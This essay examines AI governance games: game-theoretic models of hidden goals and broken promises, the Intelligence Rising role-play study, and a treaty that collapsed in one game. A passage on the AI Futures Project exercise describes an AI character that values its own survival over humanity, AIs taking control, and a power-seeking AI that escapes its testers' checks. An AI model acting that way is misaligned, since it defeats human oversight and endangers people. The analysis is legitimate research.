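# Hidden incentives in AI governance games: public aims and private goals

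## How a game represents public aims and private goals

An AI governance game is a simplified version of how the parties that shape advanced AI deal with one another. The players are the companies that build it, known as labs, the states that compete over it and the regulators that oversee it. Each player has something to gain or lose, and its result depends partly on what the others do. Researchers use these games to study situations they cannot stage in reality, such as a race between labs to build a system far more capable than any before it, or a treaty under which rivals would slow down together.

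*National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), written for students of conflict between states, lists what a description of a game must specify: who the players are, what they can do and in what order, which outcomes follow, what each outcome is worth to each player, and what the players know about one another. The worth of an outcome to a player is called a payoff, a number that ranks outcomes by that player's preferences. A payoff does not have to represent money, and a player may prefer outcomes that are good for others.

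Players in AI governance also declare their aims, which may differ from their actual motives. A stated aim is the goal an actor declares to the others, usually a shared benefit such as safety. A private payoff is what the actor gains or loses from an outcome, whether or not the others know it. An actor has a dual objective when its public and private goals can call for different actions. For example, a lab may want AI to be safe for everyone and also want to build the most powerful system first, and it may not have to choose between them for a long time. Saying that "a lab wants" something is a simplification, since its safety researchers, salespeople and investors want different things. Slantchev defends treating a state as a single actor for general questions, such as what makes war possible, but warns that doing so can badly distort the explanation of a particular decision.

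Governance games take three main forms. In a role-play, people act as lab directors or ministers while a facilitator describes the situation and decides the results of their moves. Players can invent moves that nobody planned for, including secret ones, but their payoffs often stay vague. In a formal model, the author writes the payoffs as mathematics and works out what players who consistently pursue them would do. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022), for example, treats regulation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower gives its best reply. The AI company seeks commercial return, while the regulator seeks to limit AI's risks and encourage innovation. Both players' objectives are known, so their goals conflict but none are hidden. In an experiment, researchers give people or language models (AI systems that produce text)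 a game with fixed rules and record their choices.

### What a player can hide

Players can hide their goals, actions and capabilities from one another. A lab may care less about safety than it claims. It may start a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, after promising to postpone it. It may also have a much stronger model than its rivals think. An inspector who discovers the training run learns what the lab did, but perhaps nothing about its goals.

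Game theory's standard way of handling private information comes from Harsanyi (1967), *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. Harsanyi distinguishes not knowing which moves other players have made from not knowing facts about the game itself, such as what another player wants or which resources it has. A hidden action is a move that the other players cannot see at the time, so it belongs to the first category. Hidden goals and hidden capability belong to the second.

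Game theorists had long struggled to analyze those unknown facts because they seem to start an endless regress. What one lab should do depends on what it believes about a rival's goals, on what it believes the rival believes about the lab's goals, and so on. Harsanyi solved this by adding an imaginary lottery before play begins. The lottery assigns each player a type, which consists of the private facts that the other players must guess, such as the player's motive, costs or capability. A type also includes the player's beliefs about the others. All players know the odds of the lottery, but each sees only its own result. This turns the unknown facts into one more unseen move, which game theorists already knew how to analyze.

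Slantchev illustrates the method with a Cold War crisis in which the United States does not know whether the Soviet Union is tough, meaning it would rather fight than capitulate, or weak, meaning it would rather capitulate than fight. The United States values a victory at 1, its own capitulation at −1 and a war at −5. If it escalates the crisis, a weak opponent backs down and a tough one fights. If it holds back, either type escalates and the United States capitulates. If p is the probability that the opponent is tough, escalation is worth (1 − p) − 5p, or 1 − 6p, which is better than −1 only when p is below one third. Two American governments with identical goals could therefore act differently, since one that put p at 0.2 would escalate and one that put it at 0.5 would hold back.

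The analysis therefore depends heavily on the estimate of p, which Slantchev points out comes mostly from past experience with the opponent. Harsanyi's basic model also requires all players to agree on the odds of the lottery. That is a strong assumption for a race to advanced AI, because there are no earlier races from which to estimate how common each type of lab might be.

Hidden capabilities and hidden goals are closely related mathematically. Harsanyi shows that one can rewrite ignorance about a rival's resources as ignorance about its payoffs. The difference matters more in governance, because an outsider with access to a model can at least try to measure what it can do, while no comparable test exists for a motive.

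### Four labs and a shared research programme

Suppose four labs each hold 1 unit of resources, say a year of a research team's time. Each can keep its unit for its own products or give it to a shared programme of safety research. Every unit a lab gives returns 0.4 to each of the four labs, including those that gave nothing. A lab ends with whatever it kept plus 0.4 for every unit in the programme.

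| Number of other labs that give | This lab's result if it gives | This lab's result if it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Each lab ends with 1.6 if all four give and with 1 if none gives, so all of them would prefer that everyone give. But a lab gets 0.6 more by keeping its unit than by giving it, however many of the others give. The highest payoff, 2.2, goes to a lab that keeps its unit while the other three give, which leaves each of them with 1.2.

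The shared research is a public good, a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they contributed to it. Free-riding means enjoying such a good while leaving others to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that if nobody contributes, there is a free rider problem but no free rider, because there is no good to enjoy. This happens if all four labs keep their units. Defection, a wider term that also covers this outcome, means breaking an agreement or taking the action that benefits oneself but harms the group. The same entry notes that people can contribute to a public good by holding back as well as by paying, as when they limit pollution. A lab that delays a risky release contributes in this way.

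The dilemma depends on how much of the benefit of safety research goes to the lab that pays for it. If a unit of research returned more than 1 to that lab, every lab would fund it out of self-interest. A company that sells AI to hospitals may have this incentive to fund research that makes its product more reliable. The example, however, describes research whose benefits go mostly to others.

So far each lab has counted only its own payoff. Suppose a lab also cares about the others and puts a weight w on each of their payoffs. At w = 0 it is indifferent to them, and at w = 1 it values their gains as much as its own. If the lab gives its unit, it receives 0.4, and three other labs receive 0.4 each, which it values at 3 × 0.4 × w, or 1.2w. Keeping the unit is worth 1, so the lab gives only if 0.4 + 1.2w exceeds 1, which means w must exceed 0.5. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998) also made altruism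 a parameter, along with another for mistakes, in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*.

That is a high threshold for competitors. A lab with a weight of 0.4 cares a good deal about the others but still gives nothing. It would act the same as a lab that cares only about itself, so an observer who sees only that it kept its unit cannot infer that its talk of shared safety was insincere.

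### What an announcement is worth

Suppose each lab announces what it will do before the labs decide. One lab has a weight of 0.7 and intends to give, and another has a weight of 0.2 and intends to keep its unit. Each receives 0.4 whenever another lab gives, so both have reason to say whatever might encourage the others to give. The announcement "We will contribute our share" suits both equally well. If all four labs make it, a listener learns nothing about their weights.

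Economists call such statements cheap talk, meaning that they carry no direct penalty and bind nobody. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, gives the general result. If the speaker wants the same response from the listener whatever the truth is, the messages carry no information in equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

Talk can still be believable, depending largely on how far the parties' interests agree. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that communication generally leads to efficient results and the view that nobody should ever believe it. Suppose that the four labs only need a common format for reporting accidents and none of them minds which. A lab that announces its choice then has no reason to lie, and the others will want to use the same format.

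Where interests conflict, a lab can try to prove its intentions with a costly signal, an act that reveals its type because other types would lose too much by doing the same. Suppose one lab gives its unit in public before anyone else has moved. For the lab with a weight of 0.7, giving is worth 1.24 and keeping is worth 1, so it gains by going first. For the lab with a weight of 0.2, giving is worth only 0.64, so it would lose 0.36. The early gift therefore distinguishes the two labs, but only if the others don't reward it too well. If going first persuaded even one more lab to give, the less caring lab would receive 0.4 in return, which is more than it gave up, and it would have good reason to imitate the sincere one.

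Verification is any means of checking whether an actor does what it promised, so it applies to actions rather than types. Good verification would show the labs who had kept a unit, but not why. The labs may also disagree about whether they need an agreement at all. A party's no-deal payoff is what it receives if negotiations fail; writers on negotiation call it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". In the example, this payoff is 1 for every lab, so an agreement that gives each lab 1.6 benefits them all. But a lab with a secret lead might expect 1.8 without an agreement. If that lab counts only its own result, the agreement would leave it worse off, even if it speaks warmly in favor of the agreement during negotiations.

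### Why an actor breaks a promise

Suppose a lab promised to give its unit but then kept the unit. The lab may never have meant the promise, in which case its weight was 0.2 all along and the announcement was cheap talk.

Alternatively, the lab may have meant every word and had a dual objective. With a weight of 0.7, it valued giving at 1.24 and keeping at 1. Then a rival released a stronger model, and a year of the research team's time became worth 1.5 to the lab's own products, because customers who left now might not come back. Keeping the unit became the better choice, even though the lab's concern for the others had not changed. To give, it would have needed a weight above about 0.92.

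Or the lab may have expected the others to break their promises. In the arithmetic above this should make no difference, since giving lowers a lab's own payoff by 0.6 in every row of the table, and a lab with a weight of 0.7 gives regardless of what the others do. Many people do not behave like that. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) had 140 students in Zurich play a game with the same structure as the four labs. The students played in groups of four with 20 tokens each, and every token given returned 0.4 to each member. After showing that they understood the incentives, they stated how much they would give for every average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens, under rules that gave them a reason to answer honestly. About 55 percent were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another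 23 percent gave nothing regardless of what the others gave.

The same students also played ten rounds in groups that the experimenters reshuffled each time. Contributions began at about 8 tokens on average and fell by roughly 0.6 tokens a round. Fischbacher and Gächter found by simulation that contributions would decline even without free riders, because most people only partly match what others give. The average answer in the tables came to about 1 token plus 0.425 for each token that the others gave. If everyone followed that rule and expected each round to resemble the last, contributions would fall from 8 tokens to 4.4, then to 2.8, and settle near 1.7.

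The students were anonymous and could not talk, make promises or punish anyone, whereas labs know each other by name and meet repeatedly. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how fast cooperation among labs would decay, but it does give good reason to take expectations seriously as a cause separate from selfishness.

A lab's decision to keep its unit looks the same under all three explanations, but the remedies differ. A lab that never meant its promise will give only if a penalty or reward changes what it gains by keeping the unit. A lab with two sincere goals may honor its promise once the rivalry eases or its competitors must give up as much. Verification helps most with a lab that expected betrayal, because proof that the others are giving may be enough to make it give too. If rivals mistake this fearful lab for a dishonest one, they may withdraw their own contributions and confirm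 its fears. Outsiders can seldom tell which explanation fits a real lab, but someone who runs a game can assign the private goal, increase what a player gives up by keeping a promise, or let players see what the others did, and then observe which change affects their conduct.

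## Forty-three role-play games of a race to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game about a race to build radically transformative AI (RTAI), its designers' term for AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Small teams play the leaders of governments and technology companies, and the facilitator sees both their public and secret moves.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox ran the games. Alexander Saeri, the fourth author, ran none of them but led the sessions in which the other three compared what they had seen.

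Avin and two Oxford researchers first tried the idea in July 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the early versions, in which players chose their own roles and could attempt anything they could think of. Design workshops in 2019 and 2020 added fixed teams, turns and rules for research. The game is mainly a teaching tool. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge presents it on its *Intelligence Rising* page as a training workshop for present and future decision-makers.

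### One turn of the game

In the basic game, four teams represent the governments of the United States and China, an American technology company such as Microsoft or Alphabet, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. A team usually has two or three people. Each team has a budget and three kinds of power: soft power (influence and reputation), hard power (military), and cyber power (for breaking into other teams' computers and protecting its own). Its capacity for AI research is a single number that combines researchers, data and computing power.

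Each turn covers two years and includes a round of negotiation, in which the teams can promise one another anything. Each team then chooses up to two policy actions, which the players describe in their own words. They might propose a treaty, poach a rival's researchers, nationalize a company or launch a cyberattack. A government that uses one action to address unemployment has only one left for everything else.

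The team also divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances must come before others. The tree has two branches, one for AI that handles language and models the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Research at the fourth and highest level leads to RTAI. Safety research draws on the same capacity, so a company that invests in it has less left for the race.

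A team can keep a policy action or its research secret, and the facilitator then works out the result with that team in private. All teams commit to their actions before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator then resolves every action at once.

Suppose the Microsoft team has ten units of research capacity. During the negotiation it tells both governments that nobody should go further without better safety methods. It uses one policy action to found a safety institute with the American government and the other to recruit researchers away from Tencent. It then publicly puts two units into safety research and secretly puts eight into the next level of the tree. At the end of the turn the other teams hear about the institute, the recruitment and the two units, but not about the other eight or, if that research succeeds, the new capability.

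Rivals often try to uncover such a project through espionage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count the theft of AI models and research secrets among the most common events across their games. Victims often learned of the theft only near the end of a game, when the rival could already use what it had stolen.

### How a game ends

Each team has its own victory conditions, but under some conditions all the teams lose. Soft, hard and cyber power all count toward victory, so governments often try to accumulate them. Companies mostly pursue RTAI.

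When a team deploys RTAI, the facilitator judges how likely the system is to be safe, and a dice roll decides whether it is. Often more than one team deploys on the final turn. Each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe, a game with three deployments would end well only 51 percent of the time. A company that considers only the odds of its own system will therefore underestimate the danger of a race.

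In a few games the teams agree to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly. The facilitator can then apply an optional rule called the defection check, in which each party to the treaty secretly tells the facilitator whether it will comply or try to defect. The facilitator also indicates how easy it would be to cheat, which depends on how much effort the parties put into verification when they drew up the treaty. A bare declaration would be easier to cheat on than a treaty with inspectors. The facilitator thus learns directly whether each signatory has chosen to keep the treaty, which real treaty partners have to infer.

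### What the teams promised and what they did

In most games, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, most of the actors used underhanded methods in private while posing as honest and criticizing the misconduct of others in public. They give the example of a Microsoft team that signs a treaty against advancing the most capable AI before all the safety research is complete, then secretly continues advancing it. American companies often objected to developing autonomous weapons, but many times they secretly did the research anyway in return for favors from the US government.

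Companies spent a good deal of time persuading both governments that AI safety mattered. However, they often gave it low priority in their own research, according to the 2024 preprint of the study, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues). Companies close to RTAI either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it so that they would not bear the cost alone.

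This need not all be lying. Safety research in the game is a public good, like the shared programme of the four labs, and a company can sincerely want more of it while hoping that someone else will provide it. Its speeches to governments are then sincere and also serve its private payoff. In almost every game at least one team championed AI safety, and the facilitators could not tell why. They suggest that the players may have been acting on their own convictions, or that the team may have been making a cynical bid for soft power. Since soft power counts toward victory, speaking up for safety can help a team win whether or not it means what it says, so the other teams learn little from hearing it.

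No team in the games that the three facilitators observed delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, even though in almost all games the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy it the choice of waiting. Ignorance of the risks probably doesn't explain this, because many of the players came from backgrounds in which people know about AI risk. Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where interest in the subject is especially strong. The facilitators concluded that giving decision-makers more information will not be enough and that their incentives have to change.

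Players did sometimes pause development before anyone reached the most advanced systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these pauses often prevented a catastrophe, although they consider such caution perhaps less realistic. A team that joins an early pause gives up a lead it may never have gained, whereas a team that holds back a finished system gives up a victory within reach and may suspect that a rival is about to deploy its own.

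### Why treaties usually lost at least one party

Treaties to slow down or share the work were rare, and in the games that had one, at least one party usually defected. The defector was a team with substantial research capacity, which had more to gain from racing than a weak team. Many other games ended in hurried negotiations as RTAI approached, and these rarely produced terms that satisfied both governments. Some of the resulting agreements broke down within minutes into cyberattacks or military conflict.

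A result of "usually at least one defection" is possible even if each player is likely to comply. If every party complies with the same probability and decides independently, the chance that at least one defects grows quickly with the number of parties.

| Chance that each party complies | Chance of at least one defection, two parties | Chance of at least one defection, four parties |
|---|---|---|
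| 95% | 10% | 19% |
| 90% | 19% | 34% |
| 80% | 36% | 59% |
| 70% | 51% | 76% |

With four parties, a treaty would break in more than half of the games even if each party kept its word four times out of five. The facilitators' observation is therefore compatible with players being mostly honest. Their other observation matters more for designing a treaty, because the team with the most research capacity can undo the restraint of all the others by defecting.

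The study does not report why the defectors defected, and the defection check records only the decision. Fear that the others would cheat may have been one reason, because when the facilitator announces that cheating would be easy, each party also learns that the others could cheat easily. A facilitator could distinguish this fear from selfishness by asking each team in advance what it would do if none, one or several of the other parties defected, a method similar to the one Fischbacher and Gächter used with their students.

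Better verification might have helped in some of these games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues see the companies' duplicity as a reason to develop rigorous audits, but the teams rarely made audits a priority. The rules partly explain why. New AI products keep creating what the game calls concerns, such as disinformation or mass unemployment, and governments mostly react to those that have already appeared. Global stability, which starts at 7 on a scale of 10, may drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. An audit would use one of a government's two actions, and its benefits would come later and go partly to others. It would also leave open the question of what the auditors themselves have to gain or lose.

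Outcomes were best in games where cooperation started early. Avin and colleagues noticed in 2020 that agreements were easier to reach when players were inclined to help one another, when cooperation began early and kept growing, or when everyone recognized a common threat, such as after a major accident. These are impressions from a small number of games, but they are consistent with the problem of the final turn. A treaty negotiated while RTAI is still distant requires less of the leader and leaves time to develop ways to check compliance.

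### American and Chinese companies

American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute this to Chinese firms' readiness to support the state when asked. The Chinese government and Tencent teams often spent most of their turns at the same table planning their moves together, although nobody had told them to and the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. American companies typically sided with their government too, but they often wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation. They were able to bargain because their research capacity and spare cash grew to match or exceed the government's.

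The facilitators also found that China was generally better at coordinating its own side toward safe RTAI, and that players portrayed it as at least as careful about safety as the United States. They admit they have become more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

The portrayals of Chinese companies in these games may reflect a Western idea of how such companies behave. The players came mostly from Europe and the United States, many were much more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones, and none of the listed games took place in China. The facilitators themselves say that a confident portrayal is not necessarily accurate. Even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other.

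The facilitators' rulings widened the gap as well. When the American government tried to nationalize a company, it had to pass an additional check representing opposition in Congress or a challenge in court. The Chinese government could usually take over a company without such resistance. That may be a fair reading of the two political systems, but it means part of the contrast came from the game's design rather than the players' choices.

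The finding also concerns only how companies dealt with their own governments. Two teams that plan everything together have little to hide from each other, but they can still deceive everyone else. In one example from the study, Tencent runs a secret project to develop and deploy RTAI, and the American government attacks it with help from Microsoft. The Chinese teams were less duplicitous with each other, but nothing in the study shows that they were more honest toward their rivals.

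### How far to trust the facilitators' account

The same three people designed the game, ran it, ruled on the players' moves and wrote about what happened. Their rulings shape events at every turn. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a later game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator declared that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A moderator with a different view of Chinese policy could have ruled otherwise, which might have changed the rest of the game.

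The written record is thin. After each game the facilitator could fill in a form about its main events, but these forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. Facilitators also wrote reports for the client for about a quarter of the games. The rest of the evidence depends on memory, in some cases of games played years earlier, and a betrayal is easier to remember than a treaty that everyone kept. The study reports most of its findings in words such as "most", "usually" and "few". It gives no count of the games that had a treaty or of the treaties that survived, so readers cannot calculate a defection rate.

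The players tended to be younger, better educated and wealthier than the general public, and they heard about the game mostly by word of mouth, through circles interested in AI strategy and AI risk. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, 7 took place in the United States, and 8 were entirely online. Four of the client groups came from AI companies, but far more were students, trainees or members of think tanks and other nonprofits, and none of them had shareholders to answer to or a career that depended on the outcome.

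This bias pushes different findings in different directions. People who worry about AI risk should be more inclined than others to delay an unsafe system, so their failure to do so is more telling than the same result from a random group. But they may also have come expecting AI companies to behave recklessly, and played their roles that way.

The rules encourage deception. Each team can choose secrecy on every turn, and a player looking for intrigue will probably do so. In the early free-form games, Avin and colleagues advised players to make about one action in ten something they thought only 10 percent likely to happen. This is a sensible way to explore unusual futures, but it makes an event's frequency in the game a poor estimate of its real-world probability.

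The payoffs also affect how players behave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues remark that duplicity is to be expected in a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always another's loss, and they add in a footnote that their game is implicitly, though not explicitly, zero-sum. Strictly speaking, a game that all the teams can lose together is not zero-sum, because everyone has an interest in avoiding that result, but players who concentrate on beating the other teams can easily lose sight of this shared interest. The game also has an end, usually after four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*. A team that waits on the final turn has no later turn in which to make its system safer, and it can cheat its partners on that turn without having to face them again. A real company would have to live with the consequences of delaying or cheating.

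The paper acknowledges most of these weaknesses and responds to some. Each facilitator first wrote down his own answers, using only the records of the games he had run, and the three compared their answers afterwards. This reduced their influence on one another but could not remove it, since they had exchanged experiences for years. The paper also notes that at least 39 of the 43 games included some participants with expert knowledge, and argues that this made the players' actions more realistic. It defends using only four teams to represent the world on the grounds that early experiments with other roles made little difference, because actors who neither developed advanced AI nor governed those who did had few useful moves.

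Some evidence also supports role-play as a method. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on conflicts in which the researchers could compare forecasts with what the parties decided. Both experts and novices forecast badly when they only imagined themselves in another party's position. Groups that acted out the roles and dealt with one another came much closer to the real decisions. Nobody can make the same comparison for a race to RTAI, because it has no known outcome, so this research supports the method more than it supports any single result.

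Some findings depend more on the facilitators' memory than others. The claim that most teams were deceitful in most games requires many judgments about what counts as deceit, and another observer might have made them differently. The claim that no team delayed deployment is much firmer, because the facilitators offered players that choice in almost every game and would probably remember a team that had taken it. But this finding may not carry over to real companies, because the offer came when the rules left teams little reason to accept it.

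### Exercises with other rules

The published rules of Intelligence Rising have teams hide actions and research but do not provide for secret goals. Some groups have made their own versions in which each team receives goals, resources and weaknesses that it must keep from the others. Teams are then uncertain about their rivals' goals and circumstances as well as their actions. If a company suddenly stops its research, for instance, its rivals cannot tell whether it has run out of money or never wanted to win the race. Such a game would be better suited to studying sincerity, because the organizers know each team's real goal and can compare it with what the team declares. So far, these versions have produced descriptions of how to play but no systematic results.

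In the tabletop exercise run by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, one participant plays the AI, which has its own goals. The researcher Steven Adler describes an afternoon in this role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, published in June 2025. About a dozen people took part, including one who played the US president, one who played the president's chief of staff and one who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which Adler's character became steadily more capable.

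Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values, a real version of Harsanyi's imaginary lottery. The resulting character was not evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it could not have both. This is a clear case of a dual objective, since the two goals lead to the same behavior until they conflict.

A player in two other games of the exercise reports opposite outcomes. In the first, the American government feared advanced AI and pressed for an international pause. Without a deal, the United States would probably win the race and China would do badly, so China was ready to accept almost any terms that gave it a share of the benefits. The pause held, and humans stayed in control. In the second, China feared advanced AI, while the United States and its leading company cared little about the danger. China had nothing to offer that they valued more than winning,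 it could not persuade even partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, and the AIs ended up in control. An organizer thought that China could have bargained more boldly. Two games cannot settle that, but they illustrate that sincerely wanting a treaty achieves little when the stronger party is content without one.

The second game also showed the difference between hidden goals and hidden actions. The AI sought power but observed certain ethical limits. The American companies tested mainly for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would not have committed, so they did not detect that it was seeking power.

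Other exercises leave out the rivalry between teams. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency at RAND, an American research institute. All the players belong to the same committee of senior US officials, which must recommend a response to the president. According to RAND, the participants diagnose the crisis, discuss options that their staffs present and agree on a way ahead. Officials on such a committee may well have private interests, but there is no rival team that could sign a treaty with them and break it. The exercise is therefore useful for studying how one government might react to an AI crisis, but it provides little evidence about whether competitors would keep their promises to each other.

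A controlled experiment comes closer to an independent check on the race itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) matched anonymous participants in pairs, with each player representing a company in a technological race. In every round, a player could develop technology safely or unsafely. The race lasted at least 5 rounds and 10 on average, and whoever had made the most development steps by the end achieved "technological supremacy". As the title states, falling behind led players to develop unsafely. This matches what the facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw when companies cut corners near the finish, but the experiment had no facilitator who could steer the story. Because the number of rounds varied, players had no fixed final turn to plan for. Both players saw the same information, so the pressure to take risks did not depend on secret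 research by the other side.

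## One game in which a safety treaty collapsed

In one game of Intelligence Rising, a treaty to halt the development of more capable AI collapsed. Afterward, the game master and the people who played China, the United States and Alphabet (Google's parent company) each wrote down what happened, and the players also explained what they had intended. Their accounts make it possible to trace the collapse decision by decision.

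They published the accounts together on Friday, March 5, 2021, and wrote that they had played "last Saturday", so they most likely played on February 27, or a week earlier if they drafted the text well before publishing it.

Most of the players were taking part in AI Safety Camp, a program in which newcomers to the field do research in small teams. The treaty collapsed even though some of them were studying cooperation. According to *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, one of the two US players and the Tencent player were on a team studying whether a transparent reputation system could help selfish agents trust one another enough to share a scarce resource. The other US player's team studied how an AI should balance conflicting objectives.

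### What each team declared and what it wanted

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a slide deck that introduces the game to players, gives two ways to win. A team could win by safely developing a transformative technology, either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or comprehensive AI services (CAIS). AGI is a single system with roughly the full range of human abilities, while CAIS is a collection of specialized systems that together could do as much. A team could also win by keeping one of its powers (hard, soft, cyber or budget) three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone lost if a transformative technology proved unsafe or global stability fell to zero.

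Each team had two actions per turn, and at least one had to be public. A team could therefore make a generous public offer every turn and use its other action in secret.

| Team | Public position | Private aim |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Shared safety research and a halt to more capable AI | The same at first; later, keeping China from winning |
| China | Safe AI for China and the world | A decisive lead in cyber power and a weaker United States |
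| Alphabet | Responsible development with a focus on safety | Keeping its lead in AI talent; later, reaching transformative AI first |
| Tencent | Pressure on other companies to stop making AI more capable | Unknown, because its player left no account; it worked with China from early on |

Alphabet's two aims overlapped for much of the game. Its player advertised the company's safety research to attract more researchers, but he also believed that Alphabet had done more of it than anyone else.

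The US player who wrote an account of the game wanted cooperation from the start because he liked the idea, not because the rules rewarded it. He later admitted to alternating between playing a plausible American administration and an implausibly altruistic one.

### China's secret lead

China's player had played the game before. He began coordinating with Tencent early, in private calls, and later conceded that his experience had been a little unfair to the others. In an early public action, he spent four points of soft power to express concern about rapid AI progress. He asked the United States and Alphabet to share their intellectual property and methods, and said China would otherwise have to focus on its own capabilities. Meanwhile, he secretly put large resources into cyber power. His dice rolls failed in the first two rounds, but the investment brought recurring benefits and eventually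 a commanding lead.

He admitted afterwards that he had bargained for help that would let China and Tencent catch up in AI, expecting the two US players to be very cooperative about making AI safe. He had also used the negotiations to distract them from signs of the cyber build-up. He concluded that opportunists who show good will with little sacrifice and secretly build power can gain an advantage over people who are open about their good intentions.

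The treaty that the United States wanted suited this plan. A halt to AI development would prevent every team from winning through technology, but a team could still win with a three-point lead. The more faithfully the other teams kept the treaty, the safer China's lead would be. China could therefore sincerely support the halt and still pursue its private payoff.

### The Singapore Agreement

The United States first proposed only a pledge to publish all safety research. By the second or third turn, this had grown into the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where the players negotiated most of it. Under the agreement, the United States would stop capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful) at Alphabet, China would stop it at Tencent, and safety research would be in the public domain.

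The negotiations did restrain China once. Its posturing around Taiwan led to a clash in which each side sank one of the other's boats, and the game master ruled out further AI negotiations for that round. China then backed down. In a summary, the game master wrote that the conflict ended quickly because the agreement required peace to proceed.

The accounts differ on who signed. The US player says all four teams did, but Alphabet's player writes that, although the details became clearer, "the agreement wasn't signed". He may have meant only a particular round. If Alphabet never signed, its later research broke a promise the United States had made on its behalf.

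Enforcement was weak in either case. The game master noted that the early agreement had no arbiter and gave the governments no assurance of oversight. Each government was supposed to police its own company, but would gain if that company secretly pulled ahead. Inspectors from the other side would have had less reason to overlook a violation.

The agreement also left out every company that no player controlled. The game master ran these companies, which included OpenAI and Sony, and some of them continued capabilities research. The US players had expected the agreement to freeze the race and realized only at the end of the turn that it would not. Alphabet and Tencent then spent soft power pressing the other companies to stop, with only partial success. Alphabet's player became seriously worried that one of those companies would reach transformative AI first. A treaty that took effect only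 after most of the leading companies had joined would have spared Alphabet the risk of pausing while outsiders caught up, but it would also have started later.

The final agreement did not limit China's cyber power because a line was missing. In the US player's first draft, that line committed China to a no-hacking agreement and to giving up one point of cyber power. After talks with Alphabet, the US player asked China's player to post an amended draft quickly. The new draft omitted the line, and the US player did not notice because he had to sign at once to finish the agreement that round. China's player cites this as an example of his own sneakiness, but he also writes that he "neglected" to transfer the line and had not foreseen the possibility, so it is unclear whether he left it out on purpose. He later saw that the line would have let other countries blame China for using its cyber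 forces and continuing to build them up.

Losing one point would not have disarmed China, which later used seven points of cyber power in one attack. It could still have delayed a victory that depended on a margin of three, although the accounts do not give the other teams' scores. Comparing the two drafts before signing would have kept the line in.

### The permission to research cyber weapons

Once a team is three points ahead, its rivals have only one turn to close the gap. The US player writes that China "suddenly" threatened to gain a decisive advantage in cyber power. One available capabilities project would have kept China from winning, but the treaty prohibited it, and Alphabet could pursue it only if the United States ignored the violation. He approached his teammate and Alphabet about defecting, and agreed to ignore research on autonomous cyber weapons.

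The US team broke the treaty out of justified fear. Verification could have revealed the Chinese build-up in time to respond, but inspectors who checked only AI research would have had no reason to look at cyber forces. The missing line would at least have given them a reason to look.

A smaller side deal with China might also have worked. China had asked for intellectual property and wanted some of Alphabet's researchers, so the United States could have offered some of either in return for a limit on cyber power. The US player regretted not trying harder to find another way to keep China from winning. Such an offer would have been best made a turn or two earlier, because a team about to win has little reason to give up its lead.

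Alphabet then went further than the United States had agreed to and researched human-level decision-making, which opened the way to AGI. Its player reasoned that if anyone was going to build transformative AI, it should be Alphabet, because it had the most AI talent and had done the most safety research. He had already persuaded the United States to put all its research talent into "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal for AI to pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The US team's research had therefore gone toward making Alphabet's eventual gamble safer.

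The accounts differ on who was to blame. The game master describes a unilateral violation by Alphabet. The US player accepts some responsibility because he had permitted the cyber research, and Alphabet's player says the United States wanted it. None of them claims that the United States had approved the step toward AGI.

Alphabet did the research openly and everyone learned of it at once, so better verification would not have helped at this point. Alphabet's player had wanted to keep the research secret but did not understand how secret actions worked. He also mistakenly thought the research alone would produce AGI, which required one more step.

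The treaty did not specify what the United States must do if Alphabet broke the rules, so the United States player had to improvise. He had already used both of his actions for the turn. For about two minutes he might still have asked the game master to let him send the military into Alphabet, but he did not think of it in time.

### China's attack and the end of the game

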